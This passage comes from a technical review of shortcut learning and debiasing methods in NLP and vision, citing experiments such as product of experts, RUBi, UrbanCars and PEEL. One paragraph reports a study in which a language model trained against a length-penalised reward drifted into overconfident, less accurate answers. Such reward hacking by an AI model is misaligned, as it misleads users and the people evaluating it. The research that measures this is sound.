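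For the main tests, Boland and colleagues trained the teacher on 20% of the data, without shortcuts, and the student on the other 80%, with artificial shortcuts added to every diseased image. In the test images, the shortcuts were equally common in both classes. The table gives results on chest X-rays as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.

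| Shortcut | Ordinary training | Student with teacher | Ordinary training on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole image | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Small square in a fixed place | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Small square in a random place | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The student performed nearly as well as a model trained on clean data, and results on skin images were similar. But it still partly used the noise. Its rate of detecting disease in X-rays differed by 38 percentage points depending on whether the noise was present, compared with 13 points for the model trained on clean data. Guidance at the intermediate layers mattered a great deal. With guidance only at the final output, AUC on X-rays was between 0.61 and 0.68.

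The student's contribution is harder to judge. The teacher has already learned the task from clean images and could make predictions itself, but Boland and colleagues do not include it in their comparison. For skin images, even a teacher trained on 56 pictures substantially reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut, and a teacher trained on so few would presumably do poorly alone.

The clean set must also contain few images with the shortcut. In another experiment, when 5% of the diseased images used to train the teacher contained the shortcut, the student's results were already noticeably worse for the noise and the fixed square, though the randomly placed square did little harm even at 15%. Whoever chooses the teacher's images therefore has to know what the obvious shortcuts look like, which is much the same knowledge that a bias-only model requires. The method also can't be used if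 every diseased image a developer has contains the shortcut.

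## When a listed cue also carries real information

A list of suspect cues can wrongly include one the task needs. Negation is the usual example, because "not" predicts contradiction partly through annotators' habits and partly through its meaning. He and colleagues write, "It is not the features that are biased but their relation with the label."

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give an example of the difficulty. The premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts it. Without "not", the hypothesis would follow from the premise. If the word were blanked out, nobody could tell which label was correct.

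### What makes a cue illegitimate

Researchers call a correlation "spurious" for different reasons. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) sorts 287 papers by their reasons, and a paper can have several. The reasons are that the correlation won't generalise (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), is harmful (28%), or isn't one a human would use (18%). Negation's link with contradiction may well not generalise, but negation is relevant to the task and humans do use it.

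The strictest position is that of Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label:

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels), for every feature xᵢ and label y.

They assume that language understanding is a task of this kind, so any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive film reviews. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

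Gardner and colleagues explain the correlations in real datasets with a simple model of how people write examples. A writer draws an example from the balanced distribution. If the example combines "amazing" with a negative label, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again. The share of examples with "amazing" that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), which is 50% for r = 0 and 67% for r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect.

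Their test for such imbalances is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. In the SNLI counts given earlier, "sleeping" gets a z of 12 for contradiction and "opposing" gets 3.2 for entailment. With a correction for testing 28,000 words, the threshold is about 5, so only "sleeping" counts as an artefact. But the test also picks out words as ordinary as "for" and "to", which go with the neutral label. As a way of choosing suspects for a bias-only model, it is far too inclusive.

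Gardner and colleagues accept that a classifier of real film reviews can usefully use the word "amazing" as a cue. They object to its use when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language. A developer who mainly wants a classifier to keep working on new data has an aim somewhere between these two.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing single words would be enough. If "very good" and "not bad" are positive in a training set and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, every word is balanced, but a model can still memorise the word pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. They also think models should keep some default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, because texts leave much unsaid.

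In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies to Gardner and colleagues with a causal model. A feature is informative if the label's probabilities depend on it. The label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the label. This notion of invariance comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which requires it of a model's predictions. Eisenstein uses reviews like "the pizza isn't delicious" to show that a feature can be informative even though the label is invariant to it, and uninformative even though the label is not invariant to it.

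Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then helps predict a review's sentiment, although replacing it with "sushi" never changes that sentiment. Now suppose positive and negative reviews both use negation half the time, so that "isn't" and "delicious" are equally common under both labels. Neither word alone then helps predict the sentiment, but removing "isn't" reverses it.

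Perfect balance of this kind would be very rare, so nearly every word correlates with some label even when annotators have no bad habits. Eisenstein therefore recommends focusing on cues that are informative even though changing them would not change the label, such as actors' names in film reviews. These correlations depend on what people write about, which varies more between domains than what words mean. Someone still has to know which changes leave the label the same, and Eisenstein argues that any useful definition of spuriousness requires this domain knowledge.

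Eisenstein also admits that neither property separates "isn't" from "delicious". Changing either word can reverse the sentiment, so treating negation as the suspicious one needs further justification. This gap is awkward because much of the literature began with negation.

Joshi and colleagues address it by asking what a model should do with the word. They use two probabilities, both averaged over contexts:

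- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature, among examples that have the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

A feature that scores low on both necessity and sufficiency is irrelevant, and the model should ignore it. If a feature has high necessity but low sufficiency, the model must use it, but only in combination with its context. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, and concede that this arguably makes every feature in language somewhat spurious. The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features is more useful than this definition.

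Here is how these criteria apply to the pair about the differential, with "differential" replaced in both sentences at once:

| Criterion | "not" | "differential" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the word alone predict a label across the dataset? | Yes, contradiction | Only if its counts happen to be uneven |
| Does changing the word change this pair's label? | Yes, to entailment | No |
| Would inserting the word generally produce a contradiction? | Sometimes | No |
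| Gardner's verdict | Spurious | Spurious if the counts are uneven |
| Eisenstein's verdict | Not a priority for removal | A shortcut if the counts are uneven |
| Joshi's verdict | Necessary but not sufficient | Irrelevant |

The disagreement about "not" is smaller than it looks. We can keep the hypothesis and add two premises, "The differential can only shrink" (entailment) and "The differential worries exporters" (neutral). Each word of the hypothesis then occurs once with each label, as Gardner and colleagues want. Yet deleting "not" still swaps entailment and contradiction in two of the three pairs, so a model needs the word as much as before. A developer can therefore want both a dataset that is balanced by Gardner and colleagues' criterion and a model that uses "not" the way Joshi and colleagues say it should.

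### Correcting the relation without deleting the cue

A bias-only model whose only input is whether a negation word is present fits this view fairly well. Suppose 80% of pairs with such a word are contradictions and each other label has 10%. In the ideal case, a product of experts gives the main model probabilities proportional to the true ones divided by the bias-only model's. If the full input makes contradiction 98% likely and each other label 1%, as it might for the differential pair, the main model still gives contradiction 86%. If the full input makes contradiction only 70% likely, the main model gives it 23%. The correction therefore keeps a label that the meaning clearly supports but overturns one that rests mostly on how often the word appears with that label.

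Experiments by Joshi and colleagues support the idea that these losses leave the cue available. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI, then used a simple classifier to detect high word overlap, another necessary cue, from the model's internal features. The classifier was 90.5% accurate after ordinary training, 91.3% after a product of experts and 88.3% after debiased focal loss. Repeatedly removing the directions that encode overlap was much more harmful, sharply reducing the model's accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap. Removing an irrelevant cue, a planted "!!", had little effect.

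A necessary cue still matters after its correlation with the label is broken. Joshi and colleagues trained a model only on high-overlap pairs, with the three labels equally common, and it did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. Recognizing a high-overlap entailment may require only knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. The same experiment with "!!" as the cue showed no such gap. Even a good model may therefore not be equally accurate with and without a necessary cue.

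Even a narrow correction may go too far, because part of the cue's correlation with the label can be genuine. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) uses film reviews that contain a rating such as "8/10". The rating helps when the text is ambiguous but misleads when the rest of the review is negative. Bansal and Sharma estimate how much the cue changes the label on average, then train on extra copies of the examples with the cue switched and the labels adjusted to match that estimate. The method depends on correct edits, since an automatic edit can change the true label in ways the estimate misses.

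Keeping the genuine part of a cue's effect was not clearly better than removing it. On online comments, where the suspect cue was the word "kill", using the estimated effect gave 79.7% accuracy, compared with 78.9% when the effect was set to zero. On film reviews, overall accuracy was about the same (89.4% and 89.3%), but setting the effect to zero gave a better average over the four groups formed by label and cue (68.0% against 63.4%). Deleting the rating raised that average to 76.8%, from 56.3% with ordinary training, but cut overall accuracy from 89.0% to 78.7%.

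### When the bias-only model is too broad

Test accuracy falls much more when the bias-only model has learned part of the task itself. The clearest example is the CBOW model from He et al. The table shows the SNLI test accuracy of three main models after training against each of He et al.'s bias-only models.

| Trained against | BERT | Decomposable Attention | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 90.8% | 85.3% | 88.0% |
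| HYPO (hypothesis only) | 89.8% | 83.9% | 86.3% |
| HAND (overlap, negation, length) | 86.5% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| CBOW (summed word vectors) | 84.7% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

CBOW alone scores 81.2%, so two of the three main models ended up almost 19 points worse than the naive predictor they trained against. He and colleagues explain that summed word vectors can't determine a sentence's exact meaning but narrow down what it might mean. For example, if the premise is about sleeping and the hypothesis is about running, contradiction is a sensible guess whatever the word order. Training against CBOW discourages the main model from learning to use such evidence.

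How much performance the main model keeps depends on what else it can learn. Decomposable Attention matches words between the sentences without using their order, so it can learn little that CBOW doesn't already capture. BERT can also use word order and context, and it starts with knowledge from pretraining. The MNLI results fit this account, with BERT losing 2.4 points, ESIM 9.3 and Decomposable Attention 15.9. The SNLI results fit less well, because ESIM reads words in order but lost slightly more than Decomposable Attention. Perhaps ESIM could have used word order but had learned mostly word matching from SNLI. Since BERT is the only pretrained model of the three, the comparison can't separate the effect of capacity from that of pretraining.

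Training against CBOW, a broad bias-only model, also helped the stronger model, BERT, and harmed the weaker one, Decomposable Attention, on the stress test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. BERT's average F1 score over the three labels rose from 46.7 to 51.7, while Decomposable Attention's fell from 40.0 to 29.8. Decomposable Attention's F1 fell from 47.3 to 21.4 on contradictions and from 55.3 to 39.5 on neutral pairs, but rose from 17.4 to 28.4 on entailments.

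### Easy examples that still teach something

Even a narrow bias-only model can waste examples that also contain good evidence. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tried to count such examples. They took the examples that both an ordinarily trained BERT and a bias-only model classified correctly, removed one word at a time, and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label changed. If the two models' patterns of change differed enough, they counted the example as one that the models handle differently. Two annotators checked 1,000 examples, and their judgements agreed well with this measure.

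On MNLI, a hypothesis-only model and BERT were both right on 5,381 validation examples, 55% of the total, and relied on different words in 32% of these. The share was also 32% with a very small BERT as the bias-only model. On FEVER, the share was about a third for a claim-only model and close to half for the small BERT. In one MNLI example, the hypothesis-only model relies mostly on "never", while BERT also uses "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis.

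Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving such examples less weight is an unnecessary waste. That is plausible, but they didn't train a model with the weights restored, so we don't know how this would affect accuracy. As they point out, BERT may also be using a different shortcut in these cases. Agreement between the models doesn't prove that BERT relies on a shortcut either, because both should respond to "never" if the label depends on it. This matters most for contradictions, where the models agreed most.

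Utama and colleagues designed confidence regularisation, described earlier, to avoid such waste. The next table gives their results for bias-only models whose only input is the hypothesis or the claim. "MNLI hard" contains the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier misclassifies.

| Training | MNLI | MNLI hard | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 76.8% | 85.8% | 57.9% |
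| Product of experts | 83.5% | 79.8% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Learned-mixin | 80.5% | 79.2% | 83.1% | 60.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.6% | 78.3% | 86.4% | 60.5% |

Confidence regularisation doesn't reduce in-distribution performance here, but its gain is only half that of the product of experts on MNLI hard and about two thirds on FEVER Symmetric. Its probabilities are also better calibrated: in the HANS experiments, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MNLI fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points, compared with 7.7 for the product of experts.

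A more recent comparison, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025), found better results for confidence regularisation. It tested this method and a product of experts with BERT, running each five times. On MNLI's out-of-distribution test, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.7% with a product of experts and to 71.9% with confidence regularisation, which also lost less in-distribution accuracy (0.2 points against 1.1). The two were about equal on the test for Quora question pairs, at 51.3% and 52.7%, up from 33.8%. Utama and colleagues had found confidence regularisation much less effective than a product of experts at recognising non-duplicates on that test, so its weakness on heavily biased data is less certain than their results suggested.

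### Telling the intended price from damage

Defenders of these methods can reply that the methods are meant to give up some in-distribution accuracy. He and colleagues expect this drop because their loss function doesn't aim for the best accuracy on the training distribution. According to Alavi, if the legitimate evidence is sometimes wrong, a shortcut adds information about the label, and a robust model has to do without it. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this trade-off in real data too. In such cases, a developer who picks the model with the best in-distribution accuracy will miss the most robust one.

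The loss can be split into two parts, with all accuracies measured on the training distribution:

loss = (best possible − best without the shortcut) + (best without the shortcut − actual).

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by giving up the shortcut, and the second is any further loss, which is damage. In world A of the earlier example, the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the stable feature 75%, so giving up the shortcut loses 10 points, and any fall below 75% is damage. For real datasets, nobody knows the best accuracy without the shortcut, so a developer needs indirect evidence to separate the two losses.

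One way to estimate the damage from debiasing is to plant an artificial cue that is random at test time, because ignoring such a cue does not reduce test accuracy. In Clark and colleagues' Indicator test, described earlier, the product of experts scored 2.6 points below a model trained with random cues. That shortfall is damage, though the damage may be larger or smaller with a real cue.

Where the errors fall is also informative. Giving up a shortcut should cost accuracy on examples where the cue points to the right label and improve it where the cue points to the wrong one. Bansal and Sharma's results with debiased focal loss on online comments show a different pattern:

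| Comments | What the cue suggests | Ordinary training | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with "kill" | Right label | 96.7% | 94.1% |
| Toxic, without "kill" | Wrong label | 81.7% | 67.8% |
| Not toxic, with "kill" | Wrong label | 5.8% | 9.4% |
| Not toxic, without "kill" | Right label | 76.7% | 83.3% |

If the model had learned to ignore "kill", its accuracy on toxic comments without the word should have risen, because the word's absence would no longer count as evidence that a comment is harmless. Accuracy on them instead fell by 14 points, and the model called fewer comments toxic in every group. Ignoring "kill" does not explain these changes. Even a gain on the groups where the cue is wrong would not have shown that the model ignored the cue, since a model can also achieve one by reversing it, as on VQA-CP.

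Comparing methods can also reveal damage. On FDCL18, a dataset of abusive tweets, Korakakis and colleagues found that a product of experts raised accuracy on the minority group, where the shortcut fails, from 35.6% to 53.1%, but lowered average accuracy from 81.3% to 69.5%. Confidence regularisation reached 55.9% on that group and kept the average at 76.3%. The product of experts therefore lost almost seven more points of average accuracy than confidence regularisation and was no more robust, at least on this measure.

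The most direct check needs only held-out data and some human judgement. Utama and colleagues suggest that a model that relies on the right evidence should keep its accuracy on unambiguous examples, even those that contain the shortcut. A developer can collect pairs in which the cue and the meaning agree, and have people confirm that the meaning alone determines the label. The pair about the differential would qualify. If the main model used to label it a contradiction and no longer does, training has removed information the task needs.

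## When the list leaves shortcuts out

A list's coverage is the share of the data's shortcuts that it names. Developers can't measure coverage on real data because they would need a complete list of the shortcuts. Researchers instead take data with several known shortcuts, train a model to avoid some of them, and measure how its reliance on the others changes.

### Two bias-only models at once

MNLI contains at least two kinds of shortcut: telltale words in the hypothesis, and word overlap between the premise and hypothesis. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against a bias-only model for each shortcut separately, and then against both together. "MNLI hard" here comes from the mismatched development set.

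| Trained against | Loss | MNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary | 77.55% | 61.88% |
| Hypothesis-only model | Product of experts | 79.23% | 60.43% |
| Overlap model | Product of experts | 77.90% | 66.31% |
| Both | Product of experts | 78.61% | 68.04% |
| Hypothesis-only model | Debiased focal loss | 78.92% | 60.63% |
| Overlap model | Debiased focal loss | 77.66% | 69.26% |
| Both | Debiased focal loss | 78.36% | 69.10% |

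With a product of experts, the hypothesis-only model raised accuracy on MNLI hard by 1.7 points but did not improve it on HANS. Accuracy on HANS fell by less than the standard deviation between ordinary runs (1.9 points), so the drop is weak evidence that the overlap shortcut grew stronger. Using both bias-only models raised accuracy by 1.1 points on MNLI hard and 6.2 points on HANS, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

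The joint product of experts simply has one more factor. If b and b′ are the two bias-only models' probabilities, the combined prediction is

c_k ∝ m_k · b_k · b′_k.

If both models respond to the same cue, the product counts it twice. For example, if each gives one label 90% and the other two labels 5% each, the product gives the first label 99.4%, which is overconfident.

For the joint focal loss, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues average the bias-only models' raw scores and compute the example's weight from the result. Averaging avoids the double counting but weakens the effect of a cue that only one model detects. If one model gives the correct label a probability of 90% and the other gives every label the same probability, the average gives the correct label 68%, and the example gets a weight of 0.10 instead of the 0.01 it would get from the first model alone. This did not visibly hurt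 performance on HANS.

### Seven shortcuts in one dataset

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced a harder test called Biased MNIST. Each image is a grid of nine cells with a handwritten digit in one of them. Seven other properties are correlated with the digit: its colour and position, the background colour, the shape and colour of distracting objects, and the pattern and colour of a texture. Each property takes its usual value for that digit 70% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test set, which is chance.

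Ordinary training scored 42.0% on the test set. For methods that need a list of shortcuts, Shrestha and colleagues named one of seven properties at a time and averaged the scores. RUBi, whose bias-only model received only the named property, averaged 38.9%, and Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training averaged 27.2%. Learning from Failure scored highest, at 56.6%. It needs no list because it trains a second network to rely heavily on whatever is easy to learn.

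RUBi's average combines very different results. In the next table, the gap is the accuracy on images where the property has its usual value for the digit, minus the accuracy on the other images.

| Property named | RUBi's test accuracy | Gap on that property, ordinary training | Gap on that property, RUBi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor colour | 49.5% | 29.5 | 4.6 |
| Background colour | 47.9% | 31.2 | 4.2 |
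| Texture colour | 46.8% | 25.5 | 2.6 |
| Texture pattern | 43.1% | 30.3 | 5.4 |
| Distractor shape | 34.5% | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| Digit position | 26.6% | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Digit colour | 24.0% | 35.9 | 4.3 |

RUBi nearly removed the gap on whichever property it was given, but this did not protect against the other shortcuts. Leaving aside position, the gaps on the properties it was not given were between 28 and 40 points, compared with 26 to 36 under ordinary training.

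Shrestha and colleagues' statement that all methods using such labels did worse than ordinary training is true of the averages, but RUBi did better in four of its seven settings. The unnamed shortcuts can't explain the worst results. Naming digit position lowered performance by 15 points, even though the ordinary model barely used position. The drop looks more like damage from the training method. The methods were also very sensitive to tuning.

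Digit position matters little here because convolutional networks have trouble using it. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, the gaps on position rose from 2–9 points to 11–26 points. A list of shortcuts that is complete enough for one architecture may therefore leave out shortcuts that another uses.

They also gradually increased the number of properties they named, starting with those the ordinary model exploited most. Group upweighting, the third method below, weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group.

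| Properties named | RUBi | Worst-group training | Group upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 25.2% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 27.9% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 18.4% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 19.9% | 30.1% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 21.9% | 38.8% |
| 6 | 9.9% | 19.7% | 43.2% |
| 7 | 10.0% | 16.6% | 44.0% |

With four or more properties, RUBi was at chance, probably because the bias-only model had become too accurate. If all seven properties independently point to the right digit 70% of the time, a predictor that combines them is right on about 98% of the training images. The listed cues together then fail on very few images, which leaves the main model almost nothing to learn from. Longer lists therefore come closer to the case described earlier, in which the cue is always right.

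Shrestha and colleagues got similar results on GQA, a visual question answering dataset. They tried four ways of specifying the bias and scored each method by averaging its accuracy on common answers with its accuracy on rare ones. Ordinary training reached 44.8%.

| What the methods were told | Number of values | RUBi | Worst-group training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is common or rare | 2 | 44.1% | 46.9% | 47.2% |
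| Type of answer, such as a colour | 115 | 5.6% | 10.8% | 40.4% |
| The answer itself | 1,833 | – | 28.6% | 35.8% |
| Type of answer and main object, such as colours of bags | 133,328 | 22.6% | 19.4% | 33.8% |

The methods coped with two groups and failed with many, but the number of groups can't fully explain this, since RUBi did worse with 115 groups than with 133,328. Each result comes from a single run. RUBi has no result for groups defined by the answer itself, which would give the bias-only model the label.

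The same methods worked on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the only named shortcut is gender. RUBi raised mean accuracy over the four groups from 80.3% to 87.2%, and worst-group training raised it to 88.5%, though Learning from Failure lowered it to 77.8%. Results on single-shortcut datasets, which make up much of this literature, are therefore a poor guide to how methods perform on data with several shortcuts.

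### The Whac-A-Mole effect

Removing one shortcut can also increase the errors from another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* and built a dataset, UrbanCars, to measure it. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. The model must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images, and both mislead in only 0.25%.

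The next table shows the results of worst-group training with labels for one cue, the other or both. The first column gives average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training data, and the other accuracies follow from the gaps that Li and colleagues report.

| Training | Training mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
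| With background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| With object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| With both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Background labels made the model more accurate on images where the background misleads, but 17 points less accurate on images where only the object misleads. The accuracy gap for the object widened from 11.2 to 26.9 points. Object labels had the opposite effect. With either set of labels, accuracy still improved on the hardest images, where both cues mislead.

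Methods that infer the shortcut can also reduce the effect of one shortcut while increasing that of another. JTT gives extra weight to training examples that an early version of the model got wrong. When that early version was trained for one epoch, JTT narrowed the background gap from 15.3 to 8.1 points but widened the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. With two epochs, the background gap grew to 23.3 and the object gap shrank to 5.3.

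Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that few people would have listed. Many training photos of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, which often names a carton factory. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Larger models and models trained on billions of web images relied on the watermark less, but all of them relied on it to some degree. None of the carton photos in the validation set has the watermark, so the only hint of the shortcut there was ResNet-50's low accuracy on cartons, 48%.

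The evidence for the Whac-A-Mole effect is weaker on ImageNet. "A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" counts any increase in a gap, however small. For example, training on images with altered textures raised the effect of the watermark on carton photos from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this is a difference of three photos. The effect of the watermark on overall accuracy grew by half a point.

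The paper's own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate output layer for each type of edit, such as new backgrounds or altered textures, and another layer that sets the weight of each. On UrbanCars it kept all three gaps below six points. The method can counter several listed shortcuts at once, but every type of shortcut must be specified in advance, so it doesn't solve the problem of incomplete lists.

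A similar shift can occur when developers train a language model to maximise a learned reward. Reward models often favour long answers, so Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a length penalty from the reward when training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Answers became shorter as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. The same training without the penalty changed neither its expressed confidence nor its accuracy on those questions.

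They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias was removed or moved elsewhere. Telling the two apart requires measuring other suspect features in the answers the model gives after training. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind.

### A rule for which groups get worse

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi explains the Whac-A-Mole effect with a simple linear model. An input has a core feature, which is the legitimate evidence, and several shortcuts. Given the label, all of them are independent. A feature that matches the label with probability p has strength

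log(p / (1 − p)).

A shortcut is covered if training edits replace it at random without changing anything else, so that it no longer predicts the label. After training on enough edited data, logistic regression gives covered shortcuts no weight and every other feature a weight that reflects its strength. If the core points to the right label, the margin for an input is therefore

core strength + strengths of uncovered shortcuts that point to the right label − strengths of uncovered shortcuts that mislead.

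The model is right if the margin is positive. The same rule holds when the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts always predict the correct class in training and gradient descent finds the widest separation between the classes. But in that case, a feature's strength is the square of its magnitude.

Suppose the core has strength 1 and the two shortcuts have strengths 1.5 and 2. This means that they match the label about 73%, 82% and 88% of the time. The margins are:

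| Inputs | Nothing covered | First covered | Second covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | +4.5 | +3 | +2.5 | +1 |
| Only the first misleads | +1.5 | +3 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Only the second misleads | +0.5 | −1 | +2.5 | +1 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |

Where only the second shortcut misleads, the core and the first shortcut together outweigh it. Covering the first shortcut removes its contribution, and the margin falls from +0.5 to −1. In general, covering a shortcut turns a group from right to wrong exactly when the shortcut points to the group's correct label and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's strength.

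The margin is lowest on inputs where every uncovered shortcut points to the wrong label. There it equals the core strength minus the strengths of all uncovered shortcuts, so covering any shortcut raises it, here from −2.5 to −1. Worst-group accuracy therefore cannot fall as coverage grows.

This guarantee still allows the model to get worse when a developer covers only some of the shortcuts. In the example, covering only the first shortcut leaves worst-group accuracy at zero, improves accuracy in no group, and raises the number of groups that the model gets wrong from one to two. Covering only the second shortcut has the same effect.

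Partial coverage is enough when the core feature is stronger than all the uncovered shortcuts combined. If the core feature has a strength of 1.8, covering the second shortcut lets the model classify every group correctly, because the uncovered strength falls to 1.5. Covering only the first leaves 2, which is too much. Developers should therefore cover the strongest shortcuts first, but they can't tell when they have covered enough, because shortcuts missing from the list also add to the uncovered total.

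In this model, covering one shortcut leaves the weights of the others unchanged or rescales them all equally. The gap on the second shortcut widens because the first no longer compensates for it. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut, which would be a different mechanism. *MiMu* (2025) offers some evidence for their explanation. When the background and a watermark in the training images both predicted the label, the model relied less on the background than when it was the only shortcut. If shortcuts compete in this way, removing one could make the model rely more on another.

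### Edits that change the true label

The theory assumes that edits leave the core unchanged. A program such as an image generator makes the edits, and another program, the validator, accepts or rejects them. Sometimes the validator accepts an edit that changes the true label, for example by painting over the bird in a bird photo. The training set then contains an input whose core doesn't match its label.

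If the core matches the label with probability p and a share δ of the accepted edits are bad in this way, the core's match rate in training falls to p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. All groups stay right as long as δ is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where R is the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts and σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)) turns it back into a probability. Take a core that is right 90% of the time. With uncovered shortcuts that are right 80% and 60% of the time, training tolerates about 5% bad edits. If only the 80% shortcut is uncovered, the limit is 12.5%, and with full coverage it is 50%. An incomplete list therefore also makes the training more sensitive to mistakes in the edits.

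With noiseless data, if an uncovered shortcut is always right in training, a single bad edit can make a model fail wherever that shortcut misleads. In a bad edit, the shortcut agrees with the label but the core contradicts it, so a model that fits the example without using the covered shortcuts must give the uncovered shortcut more weight than the core. In Alavi's simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 examples brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. But regularisation prevents this, and a single genuine example in which the uncovered shortcut misleads gives the core some weight again.

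### The PEEL procedure and its certificate

Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn). Given an ordinarily trained model and a list of possible edits, PEEL measures how much each edit changes the model's score. Edits that change it more than harmless edits like a horizontal flip go to an audit, which checks a sample for changed labels. PEEL then retrains the model with the edits that pass the audit applied to every input, and repeats the process until no further edit changes the score more than the harmless ones do.

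Measuring changes in a model's scores detects shortcuts better than counting changed predictions. When eight shortcuts carry the same information, randomising one rarely changes the prediction because the other seven outweigh it. A test based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the score-based test found all eight.

The procedure also produces a certificate, an upper limit on the error when the accepted kinds of edit occur in use. Apart from allowances for sampling error, the limit is

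held-out error + (share of accepted edits that change the prediction) / (1 − highest plausible share of bad edits),

using the edit type with the largest second term. For example, suppose held-out error is 2% and 3% of edits change the prediction. If an audit of 50 edits finds no bad ones, up to 5.8% could still plausibly be bad. The limit is then 2% + 3% / 0.942, or about 5.2%.

The certificate covers only shortcuts that the listed edits change, and only one edit at a time, so a cue missing from the list could still cause any amount of error. It does not cover data in which a shortcut consistently points to the wrong label. It also assumes that the validator is equally likely to accept a good edit whatever the input. If a validator accepted edits only on inputs that the model already gets wrong, and the edits never changed the prediction, the model would be wrong on every edited input while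 the certificate showed little more than the ordinary error.

### Tests on deep networks

Alavi tested the theory on photos of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time in training. With ordinary training, the model scored 99.2% on in-distribution data and 0.0% on the worst of the 16 groups. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the core alone.

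He trained networks for all 16 combinations of covered shortcuts. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the direction the theory predicts. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly covered shortcut indicated the right label and an uncovered shortcut indicated a wrong one.

The theory's other predictions were less accurate. It predicted no change for groups whose misleading shortcuts were already covered, but they lost 8.5 points. Sometimes the photo itself was ambiguous, and a remaining shortcut had supplied the right answer. Bad edits also lowered accuracy gradually, whereas the formula predicts a sharp limit.

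Another experiment added four more shortcuts and left them uncovered. Covering the first four did not teach the network to avoid shortcuts in general, and it lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the uncovered shortcuts were misleading.

The effects were smaller on more realistic images. Alavi pasted photos of water birds and land birds onto water or land backgrounds and added a watermark to some of the resulting images. Both the background and the watermark predicted the type of bird in the training images.

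| Covered | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
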